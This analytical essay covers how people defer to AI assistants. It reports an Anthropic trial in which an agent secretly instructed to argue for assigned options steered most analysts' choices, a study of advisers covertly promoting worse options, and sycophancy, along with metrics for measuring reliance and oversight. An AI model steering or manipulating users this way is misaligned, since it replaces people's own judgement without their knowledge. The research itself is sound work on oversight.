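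An earlier Anthropic study shows a similar pattern. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, *measuring agent autonomy*, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because they had less to correct. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The summary calls such stops a real form of oversight, but this is too broad, because a question only gives the user a chance to notice and correct a problem, and a user who answers "yes, go ahead" without thinking doesn't use that chance.

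### Needless objections

The assistant in the example makes 125 objections per 1,000 tasks, and 45 of them are needless. A user can probably tolerate about a third of the objections being needless. But if the user gets better at the job, so that only 1% of tasks are flawed, the same assistant makes about 58 objections, and the user finds nothing wrong in about six out of seven of them.

People learn to ignore repeated warnings. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were medically sound, but a doctor who has correctly dismissed twenty alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

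An assistant that objects less often can therefore do better than one that catches more flaws. In the earlier case, where 10% of tasks are flawed and the user does no other checking, 6% of tasks get through flawed if the user dismisses half of the objections unread. That is worse than the result for a careful user whose assistant never objects. An assistant that flags only 60% of the flawed tasks and 1% of the sound ones makes 69 objections per 1,000 tasks, and nearly nine in ten of them are right. If that accuracy keeps the user reading every objection, 4% of tasks get through flawed.

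### Anthropic's trial of an agent with opinions

An assistant that objects can also steer its user, because an assistant that knows enough to object usually favours some alternative. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts hand their work to an agent, the agent writes the code and offers advice but the experts still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, using a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had.

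Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by around 3% to 4%, and otherwise end it. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and settle three other questions of method. Each of the four questions had two defensible options, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

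For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each question, and a fifth flip decided which it would favour in the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the question came up and make the best case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against it.

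Analysts ended up on the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had no influence. The 86% figure comes from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial.

| Question | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
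| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By change before and after joining, or directly with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined, or all members | 81% |

Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when their agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

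#### When the agent contradicted the analyst

In 38 cases, an analyst took a side before the agent gave its view. The analyst switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 60% is a rough figure because there were so few cases, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

新智元 describes an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude wrote the code, then argued against the plan on two of the key questions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

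Cases like this were the exception. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, often probably before the analyst had one. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Most of the agent's influence therefore came from supplying a view when the analyst had none, and relatively little from changing anyone's mind. The article compares this to anchoring, where the first number mentioned in a meeting pulls all later estimates towards it.

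#### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation to the board. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. In the planned analysis, the difference was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage, an analyst who had an estimate mostly needed to check whether it passed the board's threshold, so there was less left to argue about.

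But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the coin flips for those choices alone. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves a little less weight than the 86%, but it is consistent with the earlier choices largely settling the result. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would be checking the step where the agent's influence was hardest to see.

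#### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked about the recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four questions were about as confident in their recommendation as the rest (71 versus 73 out of 100).

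News reports overstated this result when they took it as proof that the analysts had no idea they were being influenced. The survey asked why the analysts had chosen one option over another, and a reason can be good even if someone else thought of it first. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

The less charitable reading has a precedent, though. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their own judgement. On either reading, an organisation can't learn how far its experts defer to an AI by asking them to explain their decisions.

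#### Speed, quality and the limits of the trial

The analysts who used the agent did better work in less time. Reviewers who did not know who had used it found serious flaws in the work of 3 of the 50 analysts with the agent and 6 of the 11 people who worked without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. According to 新智元, those 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in other ways, but the difference in flaws is large enough that the agent probably accounts for much of it.

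*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The two studies are compatible if using an agent helps most people but handing it everything does not.

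Anthropic's trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Analysts with years of experience in farm data might have held firmer views about how to measure productivity. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced the analysts, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, which is a minor weakness given the size of the main result.

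The biggest limitation is that the researchers had told the agent to take sides. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. But when the researchers ran an agent without such instructions, it was not neutral either, and chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Deference without compliance

This trial found carelessness among people using an assertive agent, which volunteered opinions, argued for them and contradicted analysts who disagreed. A compliant assistant would have built the analysis that the 40-minute planner asked for. The trial had no compliant agent for comparison, so it can't show whether compliance increases or reduces deference.

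The trial also can't show over-reliance, because both options were defensible and following the agent was never a mistake. An analyst who doesn't much mind which option to use loses little by accepting the agent's, and arguing takes time. The trial therefore doesn't show how often analysts would have given in to a bad argument.

Other experiments suggest that many would. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, participants gave up correct answers because a failing AI contradicted them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people rated their options in a financial or emotional decision before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Some advisers were secretly meant to promote a worse option, and this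 raised the odds of people preferring it about five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

So people defer to assistants whether or not the assistants disagree with them. Making an assistant more willing to object will help it catch more of its users' mistakes, but will also give it more chances to replace their sound judgements with its own.

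### Whether obedience keeps decisions with people

That risk is an argument for compliance. If the assistant does as told and keeps its opinions to itself, the user's priorities shape the result and the user remains responsible for it. People seem to want this control. Park and colleagues found that people rejected every AI adviser on offer in 12% of choices when they imagined consulting one, and in 38% when they imagined letting one act for them.

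The argument becomes stronger when many people use the same assistant. If it carries out each user's own plan, the results may conflict, and somebody may then notice that the answer depends on the method. But an assistant that argues for the same option every time could lead its users to produce matching reports. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research, where teams may use the models they are meant to assess.

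But obedience protects only the decisions that users make. An instruction to estimate the effect on productivity doesn't say how to measure productivity, so even the most obedient agent has to choose a measure or ask. If it chooses silently, its default takes effect without discussion. In the trial, the agent at least raised each question and gave reasons, which an analyst could have challenged. A silent default might have gone through even more often than 86% of the time.

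Turner (2026) also notes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the code and calculations in such work can all be correct while the conclusion rests on choices the analyst barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors won't find these choices.

Obedience also does little for someone whose decision rests on a mistake. The retail analyst decided to treat the blanks as dollars, and the assistant respected that decision. It is hard to see what the assistant preserved by doing so, because the analyst would have decided differently if they had known about the British shops.

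An assistant could bring up the choice without recommending an answer. KIberblick reports two suggestions from the researchers: the agent could give the best argument for each option, or it could ask for the user's view before offering its own. The trial tested neither. Asking first resembles cognitive forcing, which did not help in the heart-sound trial, and the analysts gave up 60% of their stated positions when the agent disagreed. Arguments for each option look more promising because they give the user something to weigh. However, they take longer to read, and a hurried user may just ask which option the agent prefers.

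### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times during 2025. Neither company asks for pure obedience or wants an assistant that fights its users.

The two documents give similar guidance on following instructions. Anthropic compares Claude to a good employee, who will act on reasonable instructions without demanding reasons. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, with its own rules first, then those of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. Within those limits, both documents leave the user's decisions to the user.

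Anthropic and OpenAI also agree that the assistant should speak up. Anthropic wants Claude to point out when a plan looks mistaken and then respect the person's final decision. OpenAI wants its models to mention when a request seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, but not to keep arguing once the user has decided. Both reject sycophancy, OpenAI because it erodes trust and Anthropic because it considers it a failure of honesty and of care for the user's real interests.

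Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules against steering users but give different reasons for them. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people that nudging each of them slightly could affect society far more than one person's opinion would. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis. The agent in the October trial fell short of both standards because it was instructed to argue for one side. An agent without such instructions could also fall short of them if it argued only for the options it chooses by default.

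The documents differ most on reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. Anthropic adds that people can reasonably trust a source they can't check, such as an encyclopedia, provided their trust would change if the source became unreliable. Participants in the heart-sound trial didn't meet that condition, because their trust barely fell as the AI went from 90% accurate to always wrong. In its clearest passage on reliance, OpenAI addresses emotional dependence and asks the assistant to support people's ties to the world around them, which has little bearing on whether users check the assistant's work.

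Anthropic wants its models to accept human control partly because its training methods are imperfect. A model could end up with bad values without anyone knowing, including the model itself, so people need to be able to find and correct the problem. Claude may object openly to an instruction or decline to help, but it should not resist correction by deceiving people or sabotaging their work. This obedience is to the people responsible for overseeing the model, so Claude can still tell an ordinary user that they are wrong.

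Both companies let the model judge how serious a flaw must be to be worth mentioning, and that judgement determines how often users see needless objections and how much they can infer from silence. The refund ledger is an easy case. Under either set of guidelines, the assistant should mention the British shops once and ask about the currency. If the analyst still says to use dollars, the assistant should do so, and the finance director will get a wrong total that the analyst had the chance to correct.

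## How deference and error detection are scored

Researchers have scored deference in many ways, and two scores for the same people can lead to opposite conclusions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI when they should, and found no agreed measure. The two most common measures were the accuracy of final decisions, reported in 16 experiments, and the over-reliance rate, reported in 13.

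A made-up example helps compare the scores. For each of 100 yes-or-no questions, a reviewer gives a first answer, sees the assistant's answer, and then makes a final decision. The reviewer's first answer is right 70% of the time, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Assistant right (80 cases) | Assistant wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right at first (70) | 56 cases. The reviewer keeps all the right answers | 14 cases. The reviewer keeps 7 right answers and gives up 7 |
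| Reviewer wrong at first (30) | 24 cases. The reviewer corrects 18 | 6 cases. All stay wrong |

The reviewer ends with 81 right answers.

### Agreement and self-reported trust

The agreement rate needs only the final decisions and the assistant's answers:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the assistant's answer ÷ all decisions

This reviewer's rate is 87%, which overstates deference. A reviewer who never looked at the assistant's answers would still match 62 of them, because both are usually right. The rate also doesn't depend on whether the assistant was right. A reviewer who accepted all 80 right answers and 7 wrong ones would make 93 right decisions, while one who accepted 67 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would make only 67, yet both would agree with the assistant 87% of the time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often confuse how much people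 rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula that deals with the first problem by looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

switch fraction = switches to the assistant's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

The reviewer disagreed with the assistant 38 times and switched 25 times, a switch fraction of 66%. This fraction does not distinguish the 18 switches that corrected a mistake from the 7 that created one.

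Trust scores come from questionnaires. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) asked people to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. Such ratings carry some information about behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

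Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether the trust was justified. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 may be sensible for an assistant that is right 97% of the time but reckless for one that is right 60% of the time. Researchers could instead ask people what share of the assistant's answers they think are right and compare that with its actual accuracy. However, participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment with tissue pictures estimated the AI's error rate fairly well and still followed many of its errors, so an accurate overall estimate doesn't guarantee that someone will reject wrong answers.

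### Over-reliance and under-reliance

With seeded errors, researchers can separate good deference from bad by calculating two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The reviewer in the example accepted 13 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 65%, and rejected 6 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 7.5%. The over-reliance rate is 100% minus the detection rate, and the under-reliance rate is the same as the false alarm rate.

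Neither the over-reliance rate nor the under-reliance rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance.

The over-reliance rate also mixes two kinds of failure. Of the 13 wrong answers the reviewer accepted, 7 replaced a correct judgement and 6 matched a mistake the reviewer had already made. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically, because in the first kind the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer, while in the second the person couldn't have solved the problem alone. The difference also matters for oversight, because the two failures need different remedies.

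Final accuracy is simpler but tends to reflect the assistant more than the reviewer. The reviewer's 81% is one point better than accepting every answer. Di Santi and Florida express this gain as a proportion:

(joint accuracy − accuracy of the better one alone) ÷ accuracy of the better one alone

Here, that is (81 − 80) ÷ 80, or about 1%. Accuracy can also rise while oversight decreases, as in the earlier comparison of silent and objecting assistants.

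### Judgements that change after advice

The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts (38 of 560 assessments) is an overturned rate, which compares people's judgements before and after the advice:

overturned rate = correct first judgements given up for a wrong answer ÷ all assisted decisions

The reviewer's rate is also 7%, but the reviewer had only 14 chances to make this mistake and made it in half of them, so researchers should report the number of chances as well.

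The pathology study also shows that results can depend heavily on how a correct judgement is defined. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test requires at least that share. By this standard, experts abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice from the AI and fixed 29 incorrect ones after right advice. Yet their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI's help.

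Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where the advice could have changed the outcome:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements that met wrong advice

The reviewer scores 18 ÷ 24, or 75%, on the first and 7 ÷ 14, or 50%, on the second. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

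The researchers tested the pair with 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Some people saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
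| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighted words made people more willing to accept correct advice, although the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). Trust barely differed between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change.

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the other score makes this doubtful. People who saw only the verdict switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to switch at all and almost unable to tell when they should. With highlighted words, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests some ability to tell.

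Reporting both scores can also expose a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but relative self-reliance was lower than among people who got no explanation. A single combined score can hide this, since following more advice can by itself raise the score when most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised a combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

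#### The need for a first judgement

Asking for a first judgement can change the behaviour researchers want to measure, because it is the same as cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 asked people to decide before they saw the advice. Many users of everyday assistants, like many of the analysts in Anthropic's October 2026 trial, never form a view of their own, so researchers may learn little about such users from these experiments.

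*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gives clinicians AI advice on every case except one chosen at random. The unaided cases show how clinicians decide without the AI, and they are also used to estimate how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed its advice. This method can measure the effect of the advice across a group, but it can't show which individual decisions the advice changed.

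#### What happens when the assistant repeats the user

Sycophancy causes a more serious problem for scores based on disagreement. Suppose the assistant in the example sees the reviewer's first answer and always repeats it, and the reviewer never changes an answer.

| Measure | Independent assistant | Assistant that repeats the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 87% | 100% |
| Over-reliance rate | 65% | 100% |
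| Under-reliance rate | 7.5% | 0% |
| Overturned rate | 7% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | Undefined |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | Undefined |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 70% |

The over-reliance rate looks terrible and the overturned rate looks perfect, although the assistant has changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at first, because the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. With a sycophantic assistant, that leaves out every case. The harm consists of 30 mistakes that nobody challenged, plus any confidence the reviewer gained from hearing them repeated. To measure this harm, researchers need to ask people how confident they are before and after the advice, and report the change separately for right and wrong answers.

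### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager thinks a project will take 100 hours, the assistant estimates 140, and the manager settles on 130. The weight of advice is the manager's shift divided by the gap between the two original estimates, which here is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it fully. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move about 30% of the way to the advice on average, although a study of family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk found 54%.

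The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the two sets of errors are independent and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

(person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (assistant's typical error)²]

If the manager and the assistant have equal errors, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. If the manager is typically off by 20 hours and the assistant by 10, the best weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so a manager who moved halfway toward the assistant's estimate would be relying on it too little. Researchers therefore need to know both errors before they can judge whether a weight of advice of 0.5 is good or bad.

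The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the assistant says 102 hours and the manager, for some other reason, changes 100 to 110, the weight of advice is 5. If the assistant says 100, the formula divides by zero. Many researchers reset extreme values to 0 or 1, which can hide how far people moved. Another version divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. This keeps every value between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the move. A manager who moved from 100 to 90 after hearing 102 would score 10 ÷ 22, or 0.45, which suggests moderate influence even though the manager moved away from the advice.

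Rosbach and colleagues therefore also used regression, which finds the combination of first estimates and advice that best predicts the final estimates. The weights were 0.55 for the experts' first estimates and 0.44 for the AI's advice. Regression can handle cases where the first estimate and the advice are equal, but it is less able to separate their effects when they usually rise and fall together, as they would if a sycophantic assistant shaded its numbers towards the user's.

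### Signal detection

Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory for tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. A reviewer looking for flawed outputs has a similar problem. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but some sound outputs look odd and some flawed ones look fine, so the reviewer has to set a threshold of suspicion and reject any output that exceeds it.

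A reviewer can have a high detection rate because they are good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, or because they have a low threshold for rejection and reject many outputs, sound or flawed. Signal detection theory separates these causes by using the detection rate and the false alarm rate together.

It assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of output, with the same spread. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two scores are

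sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the middles of the two curves. It is 0 for a reviewer who rejects flawed and sound outputs equally often. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to reject and negative for one who rejects readily.

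Suppose that one group reviews the work of a compliant assistant and another reviews the work of an assistant that objects.

| Group | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant assistant | 60% | 5% | 0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Objecting assistant | 75% | 15% | 0.674 + 1.036 ≈ 1.71 | 0.18 |

The second group catches more errors only because it is more suspicious, and it is slightly worse at telling correct work from errors. If the first group lowered its threshold until it also had 15% false alarms, it would catch about 81% of errors. A researcher who reported only detection rates would wrongly conclude that objections had made people better reviewers.

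More suspicion can still be an improvement. In 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, the second group would catch 15 more flaws than the first and wrongly reject 90 more sound outputs. If a missed flaw takes 100 minutes to repair, as in the earlier examples, the second group saves time as long as dealing with a needless rejection takes less than about 17 minutes. The benefit of review therefore depends on the reviewers' criterion as well as on their ability to discriminate, which d′ measures.

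Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold. In a simplified version that considers only costs, a reviewer should reject an output when its degree of suspicion is at least β times as common among flawed outputs as among sound ones, where

β = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of flawed outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

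If 10% of outputs are flawed, and users lose 10 minutes per false alarm and 100 per miss, β is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9. The best criterion is ln(β)/d′, which is about −0.06 for both groups. The first group, with a criterion of 0.70, was much too trusting given those time losses, while the second group's 0.18 is closer to the best value.

The same method can be applied to the hotel-review experiment by counting a switch to correct advice as a detection and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. This gives a d′ of about 0.04 for people who saw only the verdict and 0.23 for those who also saw the highlighted words. Both values are very low, though they are rough because they come from group averages.

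#### Small numbers, lucky catches and borrowed skill

The formula for d′ fails when a reviewer catches every error or never raises a false alarm, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction, for each rate, adds half a case to the count of rejections and one to the number of outputs. A reviewer who catches 6 of 6 errors then has a detection rate of 6.5 ÷ 7, or 93%. If the reviewer also raises no false alarms on 14 sound outputs, d′ is about 3.3. A reviewer with a perfect record on 60 errors and 140 sound outputs gets 5.1, so near-perfect scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

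A reviewer can also reject a flawed output for a bad reason. If the retail analyst had sent back the refund total because the column headings were ugly, that would have counted as a detection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models that review other models' work, therefore records whether the reviewer names the actual fault, and calls this a "right-reason hit". Researchers could score people the same way, although someone may sense that a number is wrong without being able to say why.

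Reviewers may now have an AI to help them check, so their scores may reflect the AI's skill rather than their own. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, gave a current model drafts containing errors, along with the source material. It corrected every error in all 15 runs. A candidate who pasted such a task into the assistant could therefore get a perfect detection rate without reading anything. That score may be enough for an employer who only wants correct work, but it isn't evidence that the candidate would notice if the assistant failed.

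Peh and colleagues test what people understand by switching off the AI after candidates submit their work and asking short questions about the work. An answer is right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work itself is wrong. The analyst who approved the refund total might have failed a question about how the ledger treated blank currencies, or might have answered it correctly and still believed that dollars were right, but the detection score would be the same either way.

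### Decisions with no correct answer

Detection rates are useless when several answers are defensible, as in the October 2026 trial. Researchers can still measure an assistant's influence by switching the option it favours at random:

flip rate = share who choose A when the assistant favours A − share who choose A when it favours B

If 80% choose A when the assistant favours A and 30% choose A when the assistant favours B, the flip rate is 50 percentage points. When the assistant favours each option equally often, the flip rate equals twice the agreement rate minus 100. The 86% agreement and the 72-point difference in that trial are therefore the same result on two scales.

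The flip rate can be calculated without a right answer or a first judgement, and because people are randomly assigned, a difference beyond chance must come from the assistant. But it is a net figure, so a rate of 50 points could mean that the assistant moved half of the people to its choice, or that it moved 60% to its choice and 10% to the opposite one. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) separates these movements by asking language models the same question with and without an influence, then counting changes towards and away from the value the influence promotes. Its flip rates count changed choices, unlike the net shift defined here. A person would remember the question, so researchers who study people usually have to compare groups.

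A flip rate also can't show whether people were persuaded by a good argument or just went along, whether they checked anything, or whether they would have followed bad advice. And it can only be measured when the assistant favours an option. For an obedient assistant that offers no opinions, researchers could randomise the method it uses when the instructions leave a choice open, and count how many users keep it.

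Many tasks don't end in a choice between two options. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an assistant may give arguments for both sides, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. For written work, they suggest comparing the assistant's draft with the user's final version. The normalised edit distance between the two is roughly the number of changes divided by the length of the text, so 10 changed words in a 200-word email give 0.05. A low score could mean that the user read the draft and liked it, or never read it. An important correction, such as changing the currency, may also barely affect the score. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by whether the user achieved their goal, days or weeks later if necessary, though by then many other things may have influenced the result.

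### Records of checking

None of the scores so far shows whether anyone checked. For that, researchers need process measures, such as how long people spent on an output, which sources they opened and which tests they ran. The simplest is

checking rate = outputs that received at least one check ÷ all outputs

The data can come from screen recordings, program logs or a browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used in their study of warm chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions, because heavy reliance with little checking can be a warning sign even when the answers happen to be right.

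Review time is the easiest process measure to collect but one of the hardest to interpret, because a long review may reflect care, confusion or an interruption. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of their score, because rewarding speed would favour candidates who send the AI's output unread. Rewarding slowness would penalise experts, who may spot a fault in seconds.

The kind of check also matters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. Counting both as checking would hide that difference. The most useful record is whether the person opened the source that would have exposed the error. For the refund ledger, that source is the column showing which shops were British.

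With seeded errors and a record of checks, researchers can split the detection rate into parts:

detection rate = (share checked × share caught when checked) + (share unchecked × share caught when unchecked)

Suppose reviewers check half of the flawed outputs, catching 80% of the flaws when they check and 20% when they don't. They catch 50% overall. If a compliant assistant leads them to check only 30%, the detection rate falls to 24% + 14%, or 38%. It would also fall to 38% if they still checked half but caught only 56% of the flaws in the outputs they checked, perhaps because the flaws began as their own mistakes. The detection rate alone can't show whether compliance made people check less often or less effectively. Separate rates for checked and unchecked outputs don't prove that checking causes the catches, because people may choose to check the outputs that already look wrong.

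### Measures of influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose several scores that compare people's decisions before and after advice. The influence index is

chance-corrected agreement between final decisions and the AI − chance-corrected agreement between first decisions and the AI

Chance correction removes the agreement expected from guessing. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the made-up example, guessing gives 50% agreement. The reviewer's first agreement of 62% becomes (62 − 50) ÷ 50, or 0.24, and the final 87% becomes 0.74. The index is the difference, 0.50. For the assistant that only repeats the reviewer's answers, both values are 1 and the index is 0.

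The influence index can differ between groups that agree with an AI equally often. Campagner and colleagues applied their scores to four earlier medical studies. Final agreement with the AI was 71% among radiologists reading knee scans and 72% among orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures, but the influence index was about 0 for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The radiologists had mostly agreed with the AI from the start and tended to keep their own answers when they disagreed, even if the AI was right. The fracture study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so its figures are uncertain.

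A second score covers the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. When the person and the AI agree, Campagner and colleagues look at the change in confidence. They count a rise as appropriate if the shared answer is right and a fall as appropriate if it is wrong. They add these cases to the disagreements that end well, plus the rare cases where the person reaches the right answer after both were wrong, and divide by the number of recommendations to get the level of appropriate reliance. They then correct it for chance:

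appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) ÷ (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than chance. Using confidence is an advance for research on sycophancy, because much of the harm may be unjustified certainty. But the score can still be too high for a sycophantic assistant. If the reviewer in the example becomes more confident every time the assistant repeats an answer, appropriate reliance is 70%, because 70 of the answers were right, even though the reassurance was empty in all 100 cases.

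The fracture study also casts doubt on the appropriate influence score. The AI's help halved the doctors' odds of error, the largest improvement in the four studies by that measure, yet they scored −0.22, which is worse than chance. Part of the reason may be that a doctor who is right, agrees with the AI and stays equally confident earns no credit, even if they had already given the highest confidence rating and couldn't raise it. Researchers would do better to report accuracy and changes in confidence separately than to rely on this score alone.

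### Matching measures to the chain

Trust, checking and missed errors each need their own measure. Most deference scores measure the combined result of several causal steps, so they can show that people followed the assistant but not why.

| Measure | Link it informs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | Behaviour to trust | Predicts behaviour only moderately and can't show whether trust is justified |
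| Time, sources opened, tests run | Trust to checking | A check may be one that could never have found the error |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance rates | Checking to missed errors | Mix the assistant's influence with the person's own mistakes |
| Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) | Checking to missed errors | Need known errors and enough cases of both kinds |
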